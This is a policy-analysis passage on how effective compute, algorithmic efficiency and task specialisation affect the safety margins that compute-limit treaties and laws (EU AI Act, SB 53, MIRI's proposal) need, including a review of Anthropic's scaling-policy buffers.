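A tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to very roughly 10 ECI points. By the Rosetta Stone paper's figures, such an increase adds about 0.39 units of capability, while the most capable models gain about 0.55 units a year, so it equals about 0.7 years of progress. According to Epoch AI, the record ECI score rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points in a year.

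Two benchmarks that Epoch AI rates as equally difficult show why the slope matters. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of abstract puzzles.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope q | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| The same rise in effective compute (rough) | 3,000× | 20× |

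If an outsider underestimates E by a factor of 20, a rival it expects to score 20% on ARC-AGI will score about 80%. On WeirdML, the same mistake would mean a score of about 41% instead of 20%. When the curve is steep, misjudging E near the threshold causes a large error in the predicted score, but a rival well below the threshold almost certainly lacks the ability. The outsider therefore mainly needs to know where the threshold is.

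### Sudden jumps

Researchers used to disagree about whether anyone could predict which dangerous capabilities a model would have. Ganguli and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that the loss of large models is predictable but their specific capabilities are not. Wei and colleagues (2022) then published an influential article on "emergent abilities", which appear only in larger models. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a bigger model could acquire a harmful ability without warning.

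Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers grade answers. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) summarise the reply in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, writing that a jump on one measure can be a smooth rise on another. For example, if a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises its chance of getting all ten right from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The share of correct steps rises steadily while the share of finished tasks stays near zero and then jumps.

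This reply helps a forecaster more than it reassures a state. The state cares whether a model finishes a task, since a break-in that fails at the ninth step has still failed, and the rate of finished tasks does jump. But the state can measure p on its own models, whose effective compute it knows, and roughly estimate when finished tasks will become common. It can then apply that estimate to the rival, provided the rival's models have a similar mix of strengths.

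In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) suspected that earlier studies had also tested too few models. With five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a smooth but steep curve looks like a sudden jump. They gathered 77 open models from 21 families and found that one number per model explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores across standard benchmarks, and three numbers explained about 97%. Within each family, the first number rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

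Ruan and colleagues then tried to predict scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curves on weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. The three ability numbers predicted the stronger models' scores accurately, while raw training compute did much worse, probably because the model families differed in efficiency. They also convert ability into the compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed to match it. This is effective compute with Llama 2 as the reference, so their result is good evidence that a known E would be far more useful than a declared C. However, their best predictions needed three numbers, and E is only one.

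### How well forecasts have done

According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen found in 2024 that compute could predict a model's average performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, but not its performance on individual tasks.

Pimpale and colleagues ran a test close to this question. They took 38 models with scores on six public benchmarks, fitted curves to the earlier models and predicted the scores of the later ones. The typical error was 10.2 percentage points when they predicted from training compute and 6.8 points when they predicted from general ability, which they computed from each model's results on the other benchmarks. Using general ability instead of compute reduced the squared error by a little over half. An outsider who knew only a rival's compute could expect an error of 10.2 points, and one who also knew its efficiency could expect roughly 6.8.

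On the rough conversion above, an error of 6.8 points near the middle of the curve corresponds to misjudging effective compute by a factor of 1.4 on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, or 2.2 on one as gradual as WeirdML. Both factors are small compared with the uncertainty about A. But all six benchmarks were exam-style tests of instruction-following, reasoning and knowledge, the general measure came from the same kind of test, and some of the prediction windows were only two months long.

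For frontier models, the best forecasts from release date had a typical error of 8.2 points, compared with 10.5 points for the best forecasts from compute. Release date presumably predicts better because it also reflects how good methods were at the time. Pimpale and colleagues counted only pre-training compute, and they had to use release dates for their forecasts of newer models because most frontier developers no longer publish training compute.

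Those forecasts covered AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, were 54% by January 2026 with a simple set-up and 87% with the best available. The set-up is the prompts, tools and extra attempts used with a model, and it can matter as much as a new model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one, though its training compute was the same.

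Their forecast for RE-Bench, a set of research tasks in machine learning, was far less certain. They expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Much of this uncertainty comes from having scores for only a few models. Ruan and colleagues, by contrast, were able to predict GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from the results of much weaker models, and programming ability was an especially useful predictor.

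Forecasting looks less reliable in a broader sample. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on how task performance changes with pre-training loss. A straight line fit the data closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. The S-curves above may fit some of the remaining 61%, but not others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, lists tasks on which larger models do worse and tasks on which performance falls and then recovers.

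The ceiling argument assumes that capability never falls as effective compute rises, which isn't true of tasks like these. The outsider can repair the argument by using the highest capability reached at any effective compute up to C × A, rather than the capability at C × A. That requires testing models of many sizes, including small ones the outsider might otherwise have ignored.

### General and specific ability in 2026

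In September 2026, Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee compared GPT-6 Astra with its competitors for Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Astra led the general index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. An outsider who knew only the two models' general scores would have wrongly ranked Astra above Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

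Epoch AI calculates these scores by keeping every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculating the model's ability from mathematics or software benchmarks alone (*Domain-specific ECI*). The method works for comparing models at one date, but it can't show whether AI as a whole is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because on this scale both rise at the general pace by design.

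The gaps between Astra and Fable 5.1 are only two or three points, and the 90% ranges for recent record models extend about three points either way. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found the two models level on its own index of coding agents. That comparison is therefore weak evidence, but the pattern across Anthropic's models is stronger. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, across several generations, most Claude models did better at software than their general scores would predict. The shortfall in mathematics has shrunk to within a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If developers have lasting specialities, an outsider can learn some of them from released models and adjust for them.

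A single number for general capability also seems to lose information that a few numbers would keep. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replaced the single number with four: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-and-answer tests. The four numbers predicted scores left out of the fit much better than one number did. But the lab had results for only 6% of the possible test-taker and benchmark pairings. It also had to add assumptions, such as that each new model in a family probably improves on the last, before its calculations settled on one set of skills.

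The clearest case of a specific ability improving faster than its trend comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

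General ability didn't speed up in the same way. The record ECI score rose 7.6 points in the six months to December 2025 and 7.4 in the six months to June 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, the version of GPT-5.5 in the index, scored about one point above that year's straight-line trend, well within its range of uncertainty. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, a similar measure for software tasks. At 15 points a year, that implies a doubling every four months, close to the 4.2 months AISI calculates from METR's data. Cyber ability had kept roughly to this pace until the two new models.

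The comparison is incomplete because Epoch AI has no general score for the early version of Mythos Preview that it has tested on cyber tasks, so that model may have been ahead of the general trend too. Nobody can say exactly how far the two models beat the cyber trend, because they solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

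AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved at a different point in training. It completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI doesn't say what changed between the versions. If the extra training used little compute compared with the main run, the developer could truthfully have declared almost the same compute for both.

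OpenAI's figures also suggest that Astra's gains were uneven. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Astra leads Sol by four points on the general index. Even if ExploitBench scores rose as steeply with the index as ARC-AGI scores do, a four-point lead would predict a score of only about 89%. There is less evidence from outside the tests, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Claude Mythos appeared.

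### A second uncertainty in the formula

The formula for effective compute needs one more factor to cover a particular task. Call it the task factor T, and write

E_task = C × A × T

where E_task is the effective compute the model seems to have had if one judges it by that task alone. T is 1 for a model that is exactly as good at the task as its general ability suggests. On the rough conversion of ten points to a factor of ten, Astra's T was about 2.5 in mathematics and 0.6 in software engineering, and Fable 5.1's was about 2 in software engineering.

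If C is exact and the errors in A and T are independent, their variances on a logarithmic scale add:

Var(log E_task) = Var(log A) + Var(log T)

In the earlier invented example, the outsider put the median of A at 4 and the chance that A is above 20 at 10%. Suppose it also thinks that T has a median of 1 and a 10% chance of being above 5, and that both uncertainties follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. A × T then has a 10% chance of being above about 39, compared with 20 for A alone, and a 1% chance of being above about 249, compared with 74 for A alone. If the outsider learned that A was exactly 4, the 10% estimate would fall from 39 to 20. To lower it further, the outsider would have to learn more about T.

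Multiplying the two 10% values, 20 and 5, gives 100, which the true value would exceed only about 3.5% of the time if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a secret way of training models to reason, for example, could make a rival more efficient in general and give it an extra advantage in mathematics. If the two errors always moved together, 100 would be the correct 10% value.

The spread of 5 in this example is wider than the spread Pimpale and colleagues found on exam-style tests, because targeted training makes T less predictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that pre-training loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stay fixed, even when the model's size or design changes. But a developer that wants a particular skill can add examples of it to the training data, or reward the model for succeeding at it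 during post-training, while the model's average over many tests hardly changes. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own domain.

Mertens and colleagues found a 186-fold spread on hard mathematics, compared with 41-fold on a broad exam. The effect may be visible here, since developers differ in how much they train for mathematics. A military programme that trains for cyberattacks would choose data that raise T for cyberattacks, so the outsider shouldn't treat its T as a random draw from the values seen in commercial models. The median of T for such a programme is probably above 1. Like A, T has no known maximum, so even an exact value of A doesn't give the outsider a ceiling for any particular ability. To set one, it also needs a claim about how far specialisation can go.

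### AI research, biology and hacking

Average performance over many kinds of task is the easiest to bound, because strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. Of the three dangerous abilities, automating AI research is probably the closest to such an average, because it takes programming, experiment design and judgement over long projects, and a model that is very good at one of these will still get stuck on the others. General scores also seem to overstate this kind of ability, which is the safer error for someone setting an upper bound. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped the general index. The weak point is the threshold, since the RE-Bench interval of almost eight years shows how little anyone knows about the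 effective compute at which research ability becomes dangerous, and a rival could gain a great deal from automating only part of the work.

In biology, broad scientific knowledge is easy to predict because it tracks general ability fairly well, but an upper bound on it is of little use now that models have passed the human level. On a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a best model score of 87.5%, against 60.5% for experts. The lab cautions that such tests mostly reward recall. Practical help for a person in a laboratory is closer to what a government fears, but it is very hard to predict because it depends on the person as well as the model. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for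 recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Training compute doesn't measure the user's skill, and a state's weapons scientists would be far more skilled than AISI's novices.

Hacking is the hardest of the three to bound. A developer can check automatically whether an attack on a test system works, so it can train a model on huge numbers of attempts without paying experts to grade them. Extra inference compute can also make up for weaker training. AISI limits each task in its trend to 2.5 million tokens, but it allows up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks and thinks performance would keep improving beyond that. An outsider would have to estimate T from tests of its own models, and the strongest of those models are already at the limit of what AISI's suite can measure.

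## How large a safety margin must be

A treaty has to state its limit in declared FLOP, because that is the number the rival reports, but the parties care about effective compute. The safety margin is the factor between the two. If E* is the capability line and S is the safety margin, the limit on declared compute is

C_limit = E* / S

A rival that trains a model exactly at the limit crosses the line if its algorithmic efficiency A is greater than the safety margin S. If negotiators set S at the median of A, a run at the limit has a 50% chance of crossing the line. To reduce that chance to 10%, they have to set S at the 90th percentile of A.

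### One year of unknown progress

Suppose the parties agree on a capability line of 10^27 FLOP, measured in last year's methods. The rival used those methods last year, so its A was 1. Its efficiency has since grown by an unknown factor. Suppose this factor is log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), with a median of 10× and an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho gave these figures for Epoch AI as his best guess at the yearly gain.

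In powers of ten, the median is 1 and the top of the interval is 1.70. On a bell curve, the point with 10% of the area above it is 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, so the standard deviation is 0.70 / 1.28, or about 0.545. The margin is then

log₁₀ S = 1 + 0.545 × z

where z is 0 for a 50% risk of crossing the line, 1.28 for 10% and 2.33 for 1%. This gives margins of 10, 50 and about 186. The limit on declared compute is therefore 10^26 FLOP on the central estimate, 2 × 10^25 for a 10% risk and about 5 × 10^24 for a 1% risk.

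Common estimates put GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A state that accepts a 10% risk would therefore limit its rival to runs of about that size, although the threshold it wants to protect is 50 times higher.

### The second year

Suppose a second year passes, the outsider learns nothing new about the rival, and the unknown rate stays the same. The rival's total gain is then the square of its first-year gain, so the margin needed at each level of risk is also squared. The margins become 100, 2,500 and about 34,000.

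| Limit on declared compute (FLOP) | Central estimate | 10% risk | 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| After two years, same unknown rate in both | 10^25 | 4 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^22 |
| After two years, separate rate each year | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so after two years the 10% limit allows runs only slightly larger than GPT-3's, and the 1% limit allows runs a tenth of that size.

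The last row of the table assumes that the rate of progress in the second year is independent of the rate in the first. Fast and slow years then partly cancel out, so the margin grows more slowly. Some of the uncertainty about progress is probably of this kind, since discoveries arrive irregularly. But the interval from 2× to 50× is wide mainly because researchers have measured the rate badly. If the rate is 50× this year without anyone knowing it, it may well be 50× next year too. The middle row is therefore the safer basis for a limit.

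If negotiators set a limit once and never revise it, the risk that a run at the limit crosses the line grows over time. At a limit of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the risk is 10% after one year and, with the same unknown rate in both years, about 61% after two. It passes 50% after about 1.7 years, when the median gain equals the whole margin. The 1% limit reaches 50% after about 2.3 years, so a limit almost four times lower delays that point by only about seven months.

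These calculations keep the capability line fixed. Heim and Koessler note that regulators may also want to raise a compute threshold over time. Researchers may find that models above it pose little risk, or society may get better at coping with attacks and failures. Better methods and cheaper chips also bring more small developers within reach of a fixed threshold, which makes oversight more expensive. The first two reasons would justify raising the capability line itself. The cost of oversight would not, because it makes a low limit harder to enforce without making the models below it any safer.

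### What the example leaves out

The starting point of A = 1 assumes that the rival had no undisclosed lead a year ago. If it had one, the limit has to be divided by the size of that lead. For example, if the rival began four times as efficient as the outsider thought, the limit for a 10% risk would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^25.

A more serious problem is that Ho's interval describes his uncertainty about the average rate of progress, while a treaty has to deal with particular developers. If researchers proved that the average was exactly 10× a year, the interval would shrink to a point and the formula would give a margin of 10 at every level of risk. But any developer that had improved faster than average could still cross the line with a run at the limit. Ho now calls it "clearly false" that all developers have equally good software at any one date.

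The effect can be roughly estimated from the 41-fold gap in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between models at the 10th and 90th percentiles. If that spread is log-normal and independent of the average rate, the combined standard deviation rises from 0.545 to about 0.83 orders of magnitude. The limit after one year falls to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a 10% risk and 10^24 for a 1% risk. These limits may be too strict, because errors in the compute figures account for some of the measured spread. But the calculation also leaves out differences between developers, which would lower the limits.

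The capability line in the example also refers to general ability. For a particular ability such as hacking, the task factor T adds uncertainty. If T has a median of 1 and a 10% chance of exceeding 5, as before, the limits become about 10^25 FLOP for a 10% risk and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for a 1% risk.

Finally, the rate may change. Ho published his guess in February 2026, before METR reported that the scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If a rival's scores sped up by the same factor while its training compute kept growing fivefold a year, all of the extra growth would have to come from better methods, whose yearly gain could rise from 10× to about 340×. In the example, gains that large have a probability of only about 1 in 400.

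### Why the tail is not a ceiling

Ho gave three numbers, 2, 10 and 50, and none above 50. The 1% limit depends on the shape of the distribution above 50, so the assumption of a bell curve determines it, though other shapes fit his numbers equally well.

One alternative is a distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale, so a gain is as likely to fall between 2× and 4× as between 4× and 8×. To match Ho's median and interval, it has to run from about 1.3× to 75× and give no probability to larger gains. Another alternative keeps the bell curve up to 50× but has a heavier tail above that, where a gain ten times as large is only ten times as rare. These distributions give the following limits for the running example.

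| Shape of the distribution | 10% risk | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, with a maximum of 75× | 2 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Log-normal | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Heavy tail above 50× | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 |

The three shapes agree exactly at 10%, but differ by a factor of 7 at 1% and almost 70 at 0.1%. The smaller the risk a state is willing to accept, the more its limit depends on which shape it assumes, and there is too little data to tell which is right. To observe a 1-in-100 gain once, researchers would typically need about a hundred independent yearly measurements. Perhaps ten developers work near the frontier, many of them keep their training compute secret, and their gains aren't independent because they copy one another.

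A year's progress could follow a log-normal distribution if it is the product of many small, unrelated improvements, because its logarithm is then the sum of many small terms, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. But two points favour a heavier tail. Amodei's description of occasional discoveries worth 10× suggests that a single improvement can dominate a year. The biggest known gains also grew with the size of the run, so a method that looked minor in one year could be worth far more in the next.

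Only the flat distribution gives a compute limit, 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, that rules out the rival crossing the line, because the calculation assumed that methods improve at most 75-fold in a year. Nobody has given a reason why they couldn't improve 76-fold. Under the log-normal distribution, any limit above zero leaves some chance that the rival crosses the line.

The width of a forecast's distribution affects the safety margin more than its median does. Scher's forecast for MIRI is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. It covers catch-up progress, the relevant kind for a fixed capability line that leading models have already passed. Its median is only twice Ho's, so the central limit after one year is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the limit from Ho's figures. At a 1% risk, the limit is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventh of the limit from Ho's figures. If progress continues at the same unknown rate for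 a second year, the 1% limit falls to about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 chip could perform in about three weeks at top speed.

### Gains after the training run

A compute limit applies to training, but a developer can keep improving a model afterwards. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure these later gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, and generating many answers and choosing the best. Because these techniques improve scores on different tests, they expressed each gain as the extra training compute an unimproved model would need to match it.

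Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Heim and Koessler's range for post-training is partly based on these results. The techniques typically required a one-time use of compute below 1% of the original training run. For example, a 6.7-billion-parameter model called Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools with about 0.1% of its original training compute. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute.

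Some techniques use more compute when the model runs. In one experiment, a second model rated 100 candidate answers to each mathematics problem and submitted the best. This let a 6-billion-parameter model beat one with 175 billion, a gain of more than 26×, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute. That increase matters little to a state that needs one very good answer.

Davidson and colleagues don't put much trust in the individual figures. They ran no experiments and took results from papers whose authors had reason to pick tests that favored their methods. On some tests extra training compute hardly helps, so any other improvement looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. One extrapolation for a mathematics test gave a gain of 1.2 million×, which they treat as a sign that the formula had failed. They also suspect that techniques overlap, so combining two fivefold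 gains would give less than 25×.

Ho's rate already includes post-training, so multiplying a year's margin by another factor of 5 would count some of the same progress twice. But the margin covers progress only up to the date of training. Suppose the rival trains a model at the limit of 2 × 10^25 FLOP this year and improves it next year with new post-training methods worth 5×. The parties can lower the limit for next year's runs, but the rival will still have the improved model. To keep the risk at 10% for that model too, this year's limit has to be 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 10^24 FLOP if the later gains are 20×. The extra training might add less than 1% to the declared total, so reporting it truthfully would barely change the declaration.

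This adjustment may be too large for current models, because developers already use most of the techniques in the 2023 survey before they release a model. Davidson and colleagues thought that simple methods, such as taking the most common of many answers, might give only one-time gains. But they also expected better tools, better training data and better ways of organising a model's work. The reasoning models that appeared a year later were a much larger step than any of these. Davidson and colleagues suggest that researchers look for a limit on the total gain from combining any number of these techniques. Such a limit would supply part of the A_max that a ceiling requires.

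Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers treat the capability they measure in their own tests as a lower bound and act before it reaches a dangerous level. They call the gap between the two levels a safety buffer.

### Margins in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic (2023) quantified such a buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to match its precautions to the abilities of its models. It promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning below the capability level that concerned it, and aimed for a gap equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

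A model that only just avoids the warning at one test can have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, or four-sixths of the dangerous level. The remaining factor of 1.5 lets training continue while Anthropic runs the tests, which can take a long time. To make the warning come early, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning.

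A 6× buffer is far too small for a state that sees only a rival's declaration. Under the distribution in the running example, there is about a 66% chance that the rival's efficiency has grown more than sixfold. Anthropic could use a smaller factor because it measured effective compute directly from its own models' performance, and its buffer had to cover only the growth between two tests. Even so, it warned that nobody could yet "truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models".

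Anthropic dropped the 6× buffer in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), such fixed methods could become outdated as research advanced, and the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed. Anthropic also found that testing every three months led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality, and it extended the interval to six months.

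Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger for a while. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a full assessment if it was at least 4× ahead in effective compute on tests in risky areas, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no way to convert them into compute. Instead of using a fixed buffer, its staff informally forecast how much a model's results would improve before the next assessment. If they couldn't show that a model was far enough below a dangerous level, Anthropic would treat it as having reached that level.

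Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the fourfold trigger as well. The policy still describes dangerous levels of ability, but it calls for a strong argument that a model is safe and sets no safety margin in compute. The version in effect from July 2026 requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the abilities of Anthropic's models, the precautions in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals for better precautions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if adequate precautions were not ready in time. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations,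 for instance when it has a significant lead.

Anthropic still refers to effective compute in one place, its definition of a dramatic acceleration in AI research. It gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined gain of 9×. Doubling that pace would mean a gain of 81× in a year. A compute limit would restrain the growth that comes from larger runs, but not the growth that comes from better methods.

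Anthropic gave up on a precise safety buffer even though it could test its own models at any time. A state negotiating with a secretive rival has far less information, and it can't replace a numerical margin with an argument about what the rival's model can do unless someone it trusts can test that model.

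## Where existing laws and treaty proposals set their compute limits

Lawmakers and treaty drafters have had to choose compute limits without knowing how efficient developers are or will become. Their limits range from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, and much of that spread comes from differences in what happens to a developer that exceeds them. Existing laws require the developer to report to the authorities and may require it to test its model, while the treaty proposals ban all training above their highest limit.

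### Limits that trigger duties

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Heim and Koessler explain that the developer can drop the extra precautions if it shows that its model poses no such risk despite the compute.

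The Commission can also impose these duties on a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, for example because it has many users or unusually good training data. In this report's terms, the threshold is closest to a central estimate, a rough guess at which models were as capable as the best ones when the Act was written. Regulators can correct that guess in either direction if it is wrong for a particular model.

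The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP quickly became outdated. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name only a few models above it, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but Grok 4's training run used about 50 times that much compute. Heim and Koessler read the Act's definition as referring to the frontier at any given time, so they think the Commission would have to keep raising the threshold, which it has the power to do. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Erben and colleagues have also advised raising it, to 10^26 FLOP, and reviewing it regularly. In April 2026, Ansari still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP and noted that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

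In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. No developer had officially reported a model that large by July 2024, so the order was aimed at future models. Companies planning a training run that large had to tell the government, describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 also sets a threshold of 10^26, and the count includes later fine-tuning, according to a reader's comment on MIRI's LessWrong post about its own proposed limits. The California threshold helps determine which developers have to report, but a developer below it has not proved anything about its model.

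The executive order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a crude allowance for the task factor T. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold suits such models. Biological design tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers. Researchers also know much less about how these tools improve with scale.

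### Hooker's objection and the filter reply

The best-known critic of these limits is Sara Hooker, who at the time led the research lab of Cohere, a language model developer. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere's briefing for policymakers based on her essay, suggests limits that move over time, other measures alongside compute, and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

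Heim and Koessler accept most of Hooker's premises, but they think Hooker misjudges the purpose of existing compute limits, which can be crude if they serve only as a first filter. Regulators in other fields also use such filters. For example, European law requires a risk assessment for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, which doesn't imply that every smaller platform is harmless.

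GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 support Hooker's point, because ranking their capabilities by compute would have put them in the wrong order. But on the rough figures given earlier, both training runs were probably above 10^25 FLOP, so a European regulator would have examined both models and could have discovered that the ranking was wrong.

Heim and Koessler were less successful at predicting how much developers could gain after the main training run. They suggested a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for future gains, and they doubted that such gains could make up for several generations of larger runs. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model a few weeks later. If reasoning methods cut the necessary pre-training about tenfold, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, that one advance used up the whole buffer. Their doubt about making up for several generations has held, since a tenfold gain is less than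 one generation of GPT models, each of which had until then used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

Defending a compute threshold as a filter works only if someone examines the models it catches. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that cruder measures should carry lighter requirements, and that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. An outright ban based on compute alone attaches the strictest possible requirement to a crude measure, so by their rules it would need a very high threshold, if it were justified at all.

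### Limits that ban training

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in four treaty proposals from 2025. Two of them, by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's governance team, has the lowest limits. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22.

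| Law or proposal | Line (FLOP) | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, tests and other duties, unless the developer shows the risk is absent |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequences | Reports to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Reporting duties |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^25 | Licence |
| | 10^27 | Ban |
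| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| | 10^24 | Ban |

The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000. A limit of 10^27 FLOP was well above every known training run in 2025, but OpenAI has reportedly come close to it with GPT-6 Astra. Training methods have also improved since then. If efficiency rose tenfold in a year, a run just under the limit would now be equivalent to one of 10^28 FLOP using 2025 methods, so a limit that nobody has yet exceeded may already allow much more than intended.

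### The reasons behind 10^24

MIRI has drafted a treaty that would be led by the United States and China and is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train models freely. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24, they could train only with a special exemption, for instance for self-driving cars or medical technology.

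The proposal would let people keep using existing models but limit further training of them to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ban's compute threshold, and many had published the weights, so no government could recall them. The separate limit on further training would also restrict how far developers could get around the ban by building on published weights.

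Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but a model can't be tested until it is finished, which may be too late. They regard models trained with around 10^22 FLOP as harmless so far, and they expect models trained with 10^24 to be safe too, given the algorithms of mid-2025. They set the limit at 10^24, below the level they fear, to allow for later algorithmic progress. MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect one to two years after it wrote the draft. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, a run at the limit would by then match one of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods. At 10× a year, it would match one of 10^25 to 10^26.

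MIRI also argues for caution. It hopes the dangerous level is above today's best models but doesn't know by how much, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

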